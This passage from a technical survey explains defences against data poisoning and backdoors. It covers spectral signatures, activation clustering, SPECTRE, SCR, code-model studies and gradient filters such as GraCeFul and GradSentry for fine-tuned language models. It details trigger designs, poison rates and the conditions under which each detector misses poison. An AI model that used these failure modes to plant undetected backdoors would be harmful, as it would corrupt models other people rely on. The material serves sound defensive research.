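The third proposal is to compare captures of the same page from different crawls and treat new comments as riskier. Flagging all new text would produce an overwhelming number of false positives, because any active discussion gains comments between crawls. The comparison also requires an earlier capture, which newly found addresses don't have. Poison already present at the first capture would look like part of the original page.

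While searching for real attacks on image datasets, Carlini and colleagues measured how common harmless change is. Within about nine months of LAION-400M's release, 183 million of its images had changed. The researchers inspected a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious.

They had more success in Conceptual Captions 3M when they looked for domains where the images had changed and the registration records also suggested a new owner. Even with the strictest comparison of images, only three domains matched. One belonged to a company that showed advertisements, and the other two still had their original owners, who had let the registration lapse. The search found no attack, but three false alarms are few enough to check by hand. Someone building a text corpus could try the same combination to find purchased domains, though it wouldn't help with comments, which appear without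 any change of owner.

For comments, a more useful pattern might be the same new claim appearing on many unrelated sites between two crawls. This would need testing, because breaking news or a popular joke could produce the same pattern. The agencies' consensus rule would favor such a claim, because a comment posted under thousands of articles looks like agreement among thousands of websites. To tell repeated comments from real agreement between sites, a builder has to know which sentences readers added and when, and ordinary extraction doesn't keep that information.

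## The spectral signature test on image classifiers

If the crawl record gives no sign that a document is poisoned, a defender can train a model on the data and examine what the model learned. Researchers first developed this approach for image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Pictures suit these experiments because researchers can poison some themselves and then count how many a test finds.

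*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* introduced the spectral test. In the kind of attack it addresses, the attacker might put a small mark on pictures of planes, label them as birds and add them to the training set. The trained model still recognises ordinary planes but classifies a plane with the mark as a bird. The defender has the whole training set but doesn't know what the mark looks like or which label the attacker chose.

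### From pictures to scores

The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, including any poison. Tran and colleagues then apply the same steps to each label in turn:

1. record the representation of every picture with that label at a late layer of the model;
2. subtract the average of these representations from each of them;
3. find the direction in which the results vary most;
4. score each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction;
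5. remove the pictures with the highest scores.

The defender removes 1.5 times as many pictures as the largest number of poisoned ones they expect, to allow for some clean pictures with high scores. They then train a new model from scratch on the remaining pictures.

In symbols, let *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ be the representations of the *n* pictures with one label. Their average is

*r̄* = (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

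and the score of picture *i* is

*s*ᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *v*)²

Here *v* is a vector of length 1 in the direction of greatest variation. The product inside the outer brackets is the picture's distance from the average along *v*.

Singular value decomposition finds *v*. The defender puts the representations, minus their average, into a table with one row per picture. The decomposition lists directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the rows vary along them. Each direction has a *singular value*, which measures this variation. If the rows form a long, thin cloud of points, the first direction runs along the cloud and the second runs across it. The spectral test uses only the first direction, *v*.

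The test works only if the model has learned the backdoor. A plane with the bird label looks nothing like a bird, so the mark is the model's best evidence for that label. Training therefore strengthens the model's response to the mark, which separates its representations of the poisoned pictures from those of real birds.

### Ten points on a sheet of paper

Two numbers per representation are enough to show the arithmetic, though real representations contain hundreds or thousands. Suppose a label has eight clean examples, two copies each of (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and two poisoned examples at (0,5).

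The average of all ten points is (0,1). After subtracting it, the squared horizontal distances add up to 4 and the squared vertical distances to 44, so the main direction is vertical. The poisoned points are 4 units above the average and each score 16. The highest score of any clean point is 4. A defender who expects two poisoned examples removes three points, the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

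Now move the poisoned points to (0,1). The average becomes (0,0.2), and the main direction is still vertical, though only just (5.6 against 4).

| Points, two copies of each | Score with poison at (0,5) | Score with poison at (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, (1,0) | 1 | 0.04 |
| Clean, (−1,0) | 1 | 0.04 |
| Clean, (0,1) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Clean, (0,−1) | 4 | 1.44 |
| Poisoned | 16 | 0.64 |

The two clean points at (0,−1) now have the highest scores. The defender removes both, plus one of the four points tied at 0.64, so at least one poisoned point stays in the training data.

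The poisoned points here have exactly the same coordinates as two of the clean points, so a better formula would not fix the test. The defender would need a representation that separates the poisoned points from the clean ones.

### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove that the test works if the clean and poisoned examples are far enough apart on average. Let *d* be the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one, and ε the poisoned share of the examples with that label, which must be less than half. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

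*d*² ≥ 6σ² / ε

If this condition holds, some cutoff has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it. This version applies to whole populations. For a random sample, the paper replaces the 6 with 10 and requires enough examples. It calls the constants somewhat arbitrary.

In both examples above, the clean points have a variance of 0.5 in every direction, the poisoned points have none, and ε is 0.2. The condition therefore requires *d*² to be at least 6 × 0.5 / 0.2, or 15. It holds when the poison is at (0,5), where *d*² is 25, but fails when the poison is at (0,1), where *d*² is 1.

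The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a defender can't conclude that the test will miss the poison just because the condition fails. If the poisoned points sit at (0,3), *d*² is only 9, yet they score 5.76 and no clean point scores more than 2.56. In this small example, the test succeeds at any height above 5/3, where *d*² is about 2.8.

The poisoned share appears in the condition because a small group has little influence on the direction of greatest variation. Along the line between the two averages, the total variance is

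(1 − ε) × clean variance + ε × poisoned variance + ε(1 − ε) × *d*²

With the poison at (0,5), the last term is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4 and the clean points contribute 0.4, so the poison accounts for most of the variance. With a smaller ε, the last term shrinks, and *d* has to grow to compensate. The guarantee requires a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the data is poisoned and about 77σ when 0.1% is.

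### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They chose eight pairs of labels, and for each pair they marked images from one label and mislabelled them with the other, the target label. For example, they labelled planes as birds and ships as frogs. The marks were single pixels, X shapes or L shapes. They added either 250 or 500 marked images, equal to 5% or 10% of the clean images with the target label, and tested each trained model on 1,000 marked images it hadn't seen.

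The table gives some of their results. Backdoor success is the share of marked test images that a model assigned to the attacker's label. The last column gives the same share for a model trained on clean data, which sometimes makes this mistake too.

| Target label | Marked images added | Success before removal | Marked images left | Success after retraining | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
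| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The full results cover 36 runs on this type of network. The test removed every marked image in 20 of them, and backdoor success after retraining was always within 1.5 percentage points of the clean model's figure.

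The test missed the most poisoned images, 57 of 250, in the run where the model had learned the backdoor least well, with a success rate of only 74.2%. Those 57 images were too few to plant the backdoor again.

The test also removes many clean images. With 500 marked images, the defender removes 750 images, of which at least 250 are clean. The published algorithm does this for all ten labels, because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. It therefore removes 7,500 images to catch at most 500 poisoned ones, including about 14% of the clean images. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. In the runs above, it stayed between 92.2% and 92.8% after retraining, compared with 92.67% for a model trained on clean data. But CIFAR-10 has many similar pictures of each kind, and a builder with little data to spare might lose more accuracy.

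The researchers also checked whether the test would miss poison under a label that covers varied images. They merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", and added marked cars to it. The test removed every marked car in all eight runs. When they instead labeled marked pets as cars, the test missed at most six of them.

### Why pixels and vector lengths do less well

Tran and colleagues could not detect the poison by applying the same mathematics directly to the pixels, which would have let a defender skip training. Photographs of birds differ in background, lighting and pose, and these differences affect thousands of pixels, while the attacker's mark may change only one. The direction of greatest variation among the raw images therefore has little to do with the mark.

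The mark matters much more in the representations. When the researchers added marked cars to the cat label, the largest singular value of the representations rose by 85%, but the second largest rose by only 16%. The additional variation was mostly in one direction, as the test requires.

Another shortcut is to measure only the length of each representation, without looking for a direction. Poisoned images tend to have somewhat different lengths, but they overlap too much with clean ones. In a hypothetical example, a representation has 1,000 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, and the poison shifts one of them by 6. The squared length of a clean representation is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The shift adds 36 on average, which is less than the ordinary variation among clean representations. Measured along the direction of the shift, the poison moves the example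 by 6 standard deviations.

### Splitting a label into two groups

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also start from the representations of each label but divide them into two groups instead of ranking them. They compress each representation from the last hidden layer to ten numbers, then run k-means, an algorithm that assigns each representation to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

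The advantage is that the defender doesn't have to decide in advance how many examples to remove. But k-means always produces two groups, even from perfectly clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways:

- *Size.* In their tests, clean labels split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a label with 15% poison split 85 to 15. To use this rule, the defender needs an upper limit on the poisoned share.
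- *Fit.* The silhouette score measures how well two groups describe the data. Clean labels scored 0.11 or less, but two of the ten poisoned labels scored only 0.09 and 0.10, so no threshold separates them perfectly.
- *Retraining.* The defender trains a new model without one of the groups and asks it to classify that group. A model that never saw the marked stop signs among the speed limits should call them stop signs.

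Retraining separated the clean and poisoned groups most clearly, but it requires another full training run for each suspect group. Retraining also reveals the true label of the poisoned examples, so the defender can correct them instead of deleting them.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10% poison, the method correctly classified 99.97% of the examples as clean or poisoned. The same clustering applied to raw pixels was correct for 58.6%. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs, where the attacker put a sticky note on stop signs and labelled them as speed limits, or on film reviews, where the attacker added a made-up word to positive reviews and labelled them negative. When the researchers listed the most characteristic words of each group of reviews, the made-up word was at the top of the smaller group's list, so a person could find the trigger without reading thousands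 of reviews.

However, these were fairly easy cases. The poison made up at least 10% of a label's images, and the traffic-sign backdoor didn't work at 10% or less. Subtler triggers are harder to detect. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean representations do not separate well when the attacker changes a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

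### Looking in the right direction

The spectral test can also fail when the poison forms a separate group. In the example with ten points, if the clean points at (1,0) and (−1,0) move out to (10,0) and (−10,0) and the poison stays at (0,5), the data vary most horizontally. The four distant clean points then score 100, the poisoned points score 0, and the defender deletes three clean points.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues found in *SPECTRE* (2021) that this often happens with real data, because clean images differ from each other in some directions far more than the poison differs from them. Their solution is *whitening*, or rescaling the data so that clean examples vary equally in all directions. In the example, the clean points have a variance of 50 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Dividing each coordinate by the square root of its variance puts the poison at about (0, 7.1) and the clean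 points 1.4 from the centre. Measured from the clean average, the poisoned points now score 50 and the clean points no more than 2.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so they can't measure the variance of the clean data directly. SPECTRE uses robust estimators, statistical methods whose results change little when a small number of data points are bad. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the clean data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that there are enough examples. Each representation had 4,096 numbers, far too many for a reliable estimate from 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations to fewer directions.

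If μ̂ and Σ̂ are the robust estimates of the clean average and covariance (the table of variances and correlations), the whitened version of a representation *h* is

*h̃* = Σ̂^(−1/2) (*h* − μ̂)

SPECTRE also changes the score. The 2018 test uses only the direction of greatest variation, which can miss poison that is spread over several directions. Squared length counts every direction equally and can bury a weak signal. SPECTRE's score is a compromise between the two:

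τ = *h̃*ᵀ*Qh̃* / Tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp( α(Σ̃ − *I*) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened data, *I* is the covariance they would have if they varied equally in every direction, ‖Σ̃‖ is the greatest variance in any direction, and Tr(*Q*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *Q*. *Q* gives more weight to directions with unexpectedly high variance. At α = 0 the score is the squared length divided by the number of directions, and as α grows it approaches the squared distance along the top direction. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout. In one test with 500 marked images, α = 4 left none of them in the data, while using only the top direction left 118.

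They compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, mostly using trucks labelled as deer. In some attacks, they divided the poisoned images into three groups, each with a different marked pixel, so that the images had less in common. Other attacks used a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. The table gives backdoor success after each defence and retraining.

| Trigger | Marked images | No defence | 2018 spectral test | Clustering | SPECTRE |
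|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Wave pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

With 125 one-pixel images, the 2018 test removed clean deer images and left the poisoned ones, which raised the share of poisoned images under that label. The result with 250 images also differs from the original paper, in which the test defeated every attack of that size. The two teams used different pictures and marks, and the test's success evidently depends on such choices.

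The clustering results are weaker evidence against Chen's method than they look. To make the methods comparable, Hayase and colleagues removed a fixed number of images at random from the suspect group, whereas Chen's team would have removed or relabelled the whole group. If the group contained all the poison and many clean images, random removal would leave behind much of the poison that the original method catches.

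SPECTRE's success depends on both whitening and robust estimates of the variance. In the test with 125 one-pixel images, it removed 124 with robust estimates, 51 with ordinary ones, and none without whitening. SPECTRE also did well against attacks that alter real pictures of deer, so that every label looks correct to a person. It removed all the poisoned images in each of nine such tests, including three with only 62. The 2018 test found none in those three.

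The three methods require different things of the defender:

| Method | What the defender must supply | What must be true of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 spectral test | An upper limit on the number of poisoned examples | The poison lies along the direction of greatest variation |
| Activation clustering | A limit on the poisoned share, a threshold for fit, or another training run | Clean and poisoned examples form two distinct groups |
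| SPECTRE | An estimate of the poisoned share | Robust estimates describe the clean examples well |

None of these methods needs examples that the defender already knows are clean. SPECTRE also has to identify the target label, which it did correctly in these experiments whenever the backdoor worked more than a third of the time without a defense. But the researchers gave it the true share of poisoned examples, which a real defender would have to guess.

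All three methods rely on the poisoned and clean examples of a label forming separate groups in the representations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this property latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. An attacker who knows the tests rely on this separation can try to prevent it, but the tests also have trouble with some attackers who are unaware of it.

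### When poison fills half a label

Comparisons from 2026 show that the tests can fail because the data contains too much poison. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) ran the 2018 spectral test and activation clustering on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger. The spectral column gives the chance that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

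| Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target label | Backdoor success | Spectral test | Poison that clustering flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0.0% |

At 10%, the attacker adds 5,000 relabelled images to the 5,000 clean images already under the target label, so the average representation lies halfway between the two groups. If ε is the poisoned fraction of the images under that label and *d* is the distance between the groups' centres, the clean centre is ε × *d* from the overall average and the poisoned centre is (1 − ε) × *d* from it. At ε = 0.5 these distances are equal and neither group stands out, while above 0.5 the clean examples are the outliers.

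Clustering failed for a related reason. Tamang flagged the smaller group only if it contained at most 35% of the label's images, to avoid false alarms on every clean label. When half of a label's images are poisoned, neither group is that small. Chen's retraining check doesn't depend on group size and might have caught this attack, but Tamang used only the size rule.

The fall from 0.934 to 0.811 is less serious than it seems, because Tamang replaced each score with its rank within its label. At the 5% rate, poisoned images make up a third of their label, so they can't all rank in the top few percent. Even a test that ranked every poisoned image above every clean one with the same label would get only about 0.85. At the 10% rate it would get about 0.78, so a score of 0.545 does show that the test failed.

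The size rule also raised false alarms. On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged nothing in three of five runs but about 1,500 and 1,700 of the 50,000 images in the other two. Both methods worked much better on small chest X-rays, where clustering found at least 99.5% of the poison at every rate and the spectral test never fell below 0.89. The preprint has a single author and tests one kind of trigger on a small network, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings, but the failure at 50% follows from the arithmetic.

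The same effect helps explain SPECTRE's weak results in a larger comparison. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on up to twelve attacks and gave SPECTRE both the target label and the number of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE detected an average of 86.0% of the poisoned images. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more labels, it detected 65.6% and 66.1%.

These two collections have only about 500 images per label, so poison that makes up 1% of the whole training set can outnumber the clean images under one label. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, the attacker added about 1,000 marked images to a label with 500 clean ones. SPECTRE found 50.8% of the marked images, while choosing 1,000 images at random from that label would have found about two-thirds. SPECTRE's false positive rate implies that it removed nearly all the clean images under the label, as expected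 when they are the outliers. In the seven CIFAR-10 tests where poison was 1% of the training set, and so no more than about a tenth of the target label, SPECTRE found between 83.4% and 100% of the poison.

The averages therefore don't reliably predict how SPECTRE would perform against a few hundred poisoned examples under a label with many examples. But they show that a more aggressive attack isn't necessarily easier to find.

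### What newer detectors add

Some developers still use the older tests as part of a larger defence. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) applies them to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each device runs a spectral test and activation clustering on its own pictures to select suspicious ones, and the server later uses what the devices learned from these pictures to remove the trigger's effect on the shared model. The complete system reduced backdoor success to as little as 3.88%, but most of the defence takes place after the two tests, so this figure is little evidence of their accuracy.

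Yang and colleagues also look for a shared direction, but first compare each picture with trusted ones. Their method, SCR, requires 30 pictures per label that the defender knows are clean. It mixes the representations of these pictures to match the suspect picture's as closely as possible, then subtracts the mixture. This should remove ordinary variation, such as pose or background. SCR then searches for a direction in which many of the remainders shift together.

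On average, SCR found more than 99.7% of the poison in each of the three collections, with false positive rates of 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%. It flagged nothing in the clean versions of the same data. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained, average backdoor success was below 1%. Independent tests would be valuable, because these results come from the method's developers and because most of the rival detectors did very well against some attacks and failed completely against others.

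Preparing the trusted pictures takes real work. Thirty per label means 300 pictures for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for the 200 labels of Tiny ImageNet, and someone has to make sure that none of them is poisoned. Detection got worse with only a few trusted pictures per label.

SCR's low false positive rates also depend on having many labels to compare. It assumes the attacker has targeted a single label, and it examines individual images only under labels whose shift is far larger than is typical. When the researchers switched off this comparison, SCR still found nearly all the poisoned images, but it also flagged 47% to 63% of the clean ones.

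## Spectral tests on source code and language-model data

The spectral test for images compares pictures that share a label, such as "bird". Web text has no such labels, and a language model learns from a page by predicting each of its tokens in turn. A defender applying the test to text therefore has to make several choices that are already fixed for an image classifier.

### Choices the labels used to make

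The defender must first decide which documents to compare with each other. Treating the whole training set as one group is simplest, but the poison then has to stand out against all the ordinary variation at once, including differences in language, topic, format and length.

The defender must also decide how to represent a whole document, because at a given layer a language model produces one representation per token, while an image classifier produces one per picture. Averaging the token representations can hide a trigger. If the trigger shifts the representations of ten tokens in a 1,700-token document, the average moves by only 1/170 of that shift. Using a single token, such as the last one, avoids this dilution but may miss a trigger that appeared much earlier.

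In a mixed collection, the direction of greatest variation may separate English from German, or prose from tables, and the trace of the poison may lie along the tenth or fiftieth direction. Defenders of text and code datasets therefore often sum the squared distances along the top *k* directions instead of only the first.

The 2018 procedure trains one model on the suspect data and another on the cleaned data. This is affordable for a small classifier but expensive for a large language model, which must be pretrained twice. Running the first model over every document adds roughly a third of the compute of a training run.

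A smaller model might be enough for the first step, since the smallest models that Souly and colleagues trained learned the backdoor from the same 250 documents as the largest. On the same text, a model with 600 million parameters needs about 5% of the computation of one with 13 billion. However, Souly and colleagues didn't train a model that small on close to the 260 billion tokens they used for the larger one, so it might not learn the backdoor when trained on that much text.

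### Code models and the usual settings

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the spectral test to source code in 2022. According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, they got the best results from the outputs of a model's encoder and attention layers, and found that ten or more directions worked better than one. Later researchers mostly kept ten directions and removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned. Some found the test better than activation clustering, but researchers generally concluded that it didn't work well enough.

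The newer study tested whether the settings were to blame. It used models that describe Python functions in a sentence. The poisoned examples taught them to answer with one fixed sentence, which claims that the function loads safely from the disk. The study used three kinds of trigger:

- a *fixed* trigger is the same piece of useless code every time;
- a *grammatical* trigger is useless code generated at random from a set of rules;
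- an *adaptive* trigger varies with the function that contains it.

Poison made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. Without a defence, all nine attacks worked 100% of the time. The researchers then tried 28 settings of the spectral test against each attack, varying *k* (seven values from 1 to 50), the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). The 252 combinations took 1,260 hours on A100 chips, or about five hours each.

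At 1% poison, the usual setting already reduced attack success to zero for all three triggers. The table gives attack success at the higher poisoning rates after removal and retraining.

| Trigger | Poison rate | Usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
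| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The study reports that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine cases, by an average of 41.67 percentage points. One of the six is a tie at 0%, so the usual setting was suboptimal in only five cases, by an average of 50 points.

These figures show what the test could achieve with perfect tuning. The researchers chose the best setting by retraining a model for each one and trying the trigger on it, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

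The study offers one based on the poison rate. At a 1% rate, attack success averaged 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. This is consistent with how the test works, because a small group of poisoned examples adds little variance, so its trace is unlikely to appear in the first few directions. The study recommends using few directions at higher rates, but the evidence is weak. At 5%, attack success averaged 75.9% with few directions and 82.2% with many, a difference well within the margins of error.

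To apply the rule, a defender needs a rough estimate of the poison rate. The study suggests getting one by testing the model on held-out data from the same suspect source. Models trained with 10% poison scored about 26 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to the correct summary, compared with 17.7 for a clean model, because the repeated sentence is easy to predict. At 1%, the gain was less than 2 points. A defender who sees no suspicious gain would assume a low rate, which is also the sensible assumption for web data, and use many directions.

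A smaller test with 1% poison used a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters. Increasing *k* from 10 to 50 halved the success rate of the adaptive trigger, from 25% to 12.5%, and of the grammatical trigger, from 100% to 50%. The fixed trigger still worked every time. The defense's easy success at 1% on the older models evidently doesn't extend to every model.

### Counting the poison that remains

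Researchers often compare detectors by *recall*, the share of poisoned examples that a detector finds. The study proposes *negative predictive value* (NPV) instead, which is the share of the remaining data that is clean. If ε is the poisoned share of the original data, *R* is the recall and *q* is the share of the data removed, then

NPV = 1 − ε(1 − *R*) / (1 − *q*)

Across all experiments, NPV had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the defence's success, compared with 0.31 for recall. The formula partly explains this advantage. NPV and recall always rank settings in the same order when ε and *q* are fixed, but NPV is more useful for comparing attacks of different sizes, because finding 90% of a large amount of poison leaves more behind than finding 90% of a small amount.

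Whether a backdoor survives depends on more than how many poisoned examples remain. At 5% poison, the best settings that removed 15% of the data had an NPV of 99.83% for the fixed trigger and 99.67% for the adaptive one. By the formula, they found about 97% of the fixed-trigger examples and 94% of the adaptive ones. Although more adaptive examples remained, the adaptive trigger never worked, while the fixed trigger still worked 28% of the time. The adaptive trigger looks different in every function, so a model probably needs more examples to learn it.

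NPV is also useful only to researchers, because calculating it requires knowing which of the remaining examples are poisoned, and a defender who knew that would delete them.

The study also found that the adaptive-trigger examples the test missed with CodeBERT's representations were longer than the ones it caught, averaging 164 tokens against 126 at the 5% rate. With CodeT5's representations, the missed examples were shorter, averaging 44 tokens against 59. Length apparently affects the scores of both models, in opposite directions, even though it is unrelated to whether a function is poisoned.

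### What the guarantee asks for in pretraining

Even 1% is a lot of poison for a pretraining dataset. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used made up only 0.00016% of their 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The spectral test's guarantee requires the squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages to be at least 6σ²/ε. With ε at 0.0000016, the distance must be

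√(6 / 0.0000016) × σ ≈ 1,900σ

The averages must be nearly 2,000 standard deviations apart. This figure assumes that clean documents are as long as poisoned ones, so that the poisoned share of documents equals the poisoned share of tokens. The training set would then contain about 155 million documents. If the clean documents are shorter, there are more of them and the required distance is even greater.

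No realistic trigger is likely to move representations that far, so the guarantee is useless here. Detection may still be possible, because the guarantee has to hold for any data whose variance stays below σ², including data with very awkward outliers, and real data may be easier.

Suppose the defender somehow knew the right direction, and clean documents followed a bell curve along it. About one clean document in a billion would be more than 6σ above the average, so the defender would expect none, or perhaps one, among 155 million. If the poisoned documents were centred at 8σ with the same spread, a cutoff at 6σ would catch about 98% of them. Real web text has far more extreme outliers than a bell curve, such as price lists and pages of broken characters, so there would be more false alarms, but 8σ is still far below 1,900σ.

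Finding the direction is harder. Poison adds about ε*d*² to the variance along the line between the two averages, where *d* is the distance between them. This addition reaches σ² only when *d* is almost 800σ. At smaller distances, the direction of greatest variation in the whole corpus will probably reflect an ordinary difference between documents.

Dividing the corpus into groups by source or topic makes the task easier. The table gives the distance that the guarantee requires if all 250 poisoned documents fall into one group.

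| Documents in the group | Poisoned share | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 155 million (whole corpus) | 0.00016% | about 1,900σ |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 155σ |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 15σ |
| 1,000 | 25% | 5σ |

Documents on one topic also resemble each other more than documents in general, so σ may be smaller within a group. The crawl record lists the host of every page, so it could be used to group pages by website. But this grouping helps only if the poison is concentrated on a few sites. If the 250 documents came from 250 websites with 10,000 pages each, every group would contain only one poisoned document, which is too few to form a pattern.

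Grouping by topic might work better for the poison in this experiment. Each poisoned document begins with an ordinary excerpt, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, and a topic sorter might well group all that gibberish together. A perplexity filter would probably find it too, with much less effort. The spectral test is more relevant to backdoors that produce fluent text, for which nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough.

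### Looking at gradients instead

Some newer methods look for poison without first training a model on the suspect data. They examine each example's *gradient*, a list of numbers describing how training on that example would adjust each of the model's parameters. These methods are designed for fine-tuning, where a defender can calculate the gradients with the existing pretrained model.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, describe a method called GraCeFul. It works in five steps:

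1. calculate each example's gradient at the output layer, which turns the model's last representation into a probability for every possible token;
2. apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites this table of numbers as a sum of waves;
3. keep the slowest waves, 1/64 of the total, and compress them to 32 numbers;
4. split the examples into two clusters;
5. delete the smaller cluster.

The "frequencies" here describe how quickly the numbers change from one row or column of the table to the next, not rhythms in the text. Wu and colleagues use them because earlier research suggests that a model learns a backdoor faster than its normal task, and that the difference shows up at low frequencies. This explanation isn't entirely convincing, because the order of the columns is arbitrary, and reordering them would change which patterns count as low-frequency. The ablation tests varied the layer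 and the clustering method but not the transform, so they don't show how much the transform contributes.

GraCeFul worked well in experiments that fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-and-answer datasets, in which 10% of the examples had a trigger in the input and a misleading link added to the answer. It found at least 98.4% of the poisoned examples in three of the datasets and 87% to 89% in the fourth, WebQA. Attack success fell to zero in all 12 tests. On one dataset, filtering took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for fine-tuning.

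Detection worked with gradients from the output layer or the last attention layer, but with those from the first attention layer, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

### One gradient at a time

GraCeFul always deletes the smaller of two clusters, so it deletes something even when the data are clean. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each example separately instead. They take the 16 largest singular values of its gradient, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and measure how evenly they are spread:

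*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₆ log *p*₁₆) / log 16, with *p*ⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

*H* is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example scores higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from it. They set the cutoff at the lowest point between the two peaks in the score distribution, or at 0.7 if there aren't two peaks.

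GradSentry is a spectral method in the same mathematical sense as the 2018 test, but it looks for directions within one example's gradient rather than across many examples. An example's score therefore doesn't depend on how much of the data is poisoned. GradSentry found all the poison in 16 tests on the same four datasets, including tests where the trigger was rewriting the question in the style of the Bible. It also found all the poison at every rate tested, from 1% to 90%.

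Its false positive rate varies. Zhao and colleagues ran three methods on data with no poison, and the table shows the share of examples that each method flagged. The third method, CUBE, clusters representations.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.6% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.58% |

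GradSentry is clearly the best of the three here. But even with a false-positive rate of 0.06%, it would flag about 93,000 clean documents in a corpus of 155 million, and with a rate of 10.6% it would flag more than 16 million.

A simpler possible explanation for GradSentry's success is that it detects long answers as much as backdoors. The gradient at the output layer is a sum with one term for each token the model has to predict, and each term has only one nonzero singular value. If training counts only the tokens of the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, an example with a one-word answer will score close to 0, and longer answers can score higher. Every attack in the main tests lengthened the answer by adding the same phrase with a link to the end.

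If so, it could fail on web pages, where the model has to predict hundreds of tokens for clean and poisoned pages alike. Zhao and colleagues say that its use in pretraining needs further investigation. Neither they nor Wu's team tested tarpit pages or the output of a poisoning service.

The computing time needed for scoring appears manageable. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model, so one chip would need between 860 and 2,150 hours to score 155 million examples. Web pages would take considerably longer because they are much longer than the questions and answers in those examples, but the work is easy to divide among many chips. GraCeFul scales much worse if its clustering compares every pair of examples, because 155 million documents form about 12 quadrillion pairs.

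### Rhythms of surprise

A third group of spectral methods is designed to recognise machine-written text, whether or not it is poisoned. Like a perplexity filter, these methods start from the probability a language model gives to each token, but they measure how the values rise and fall through the text rather than only their average.

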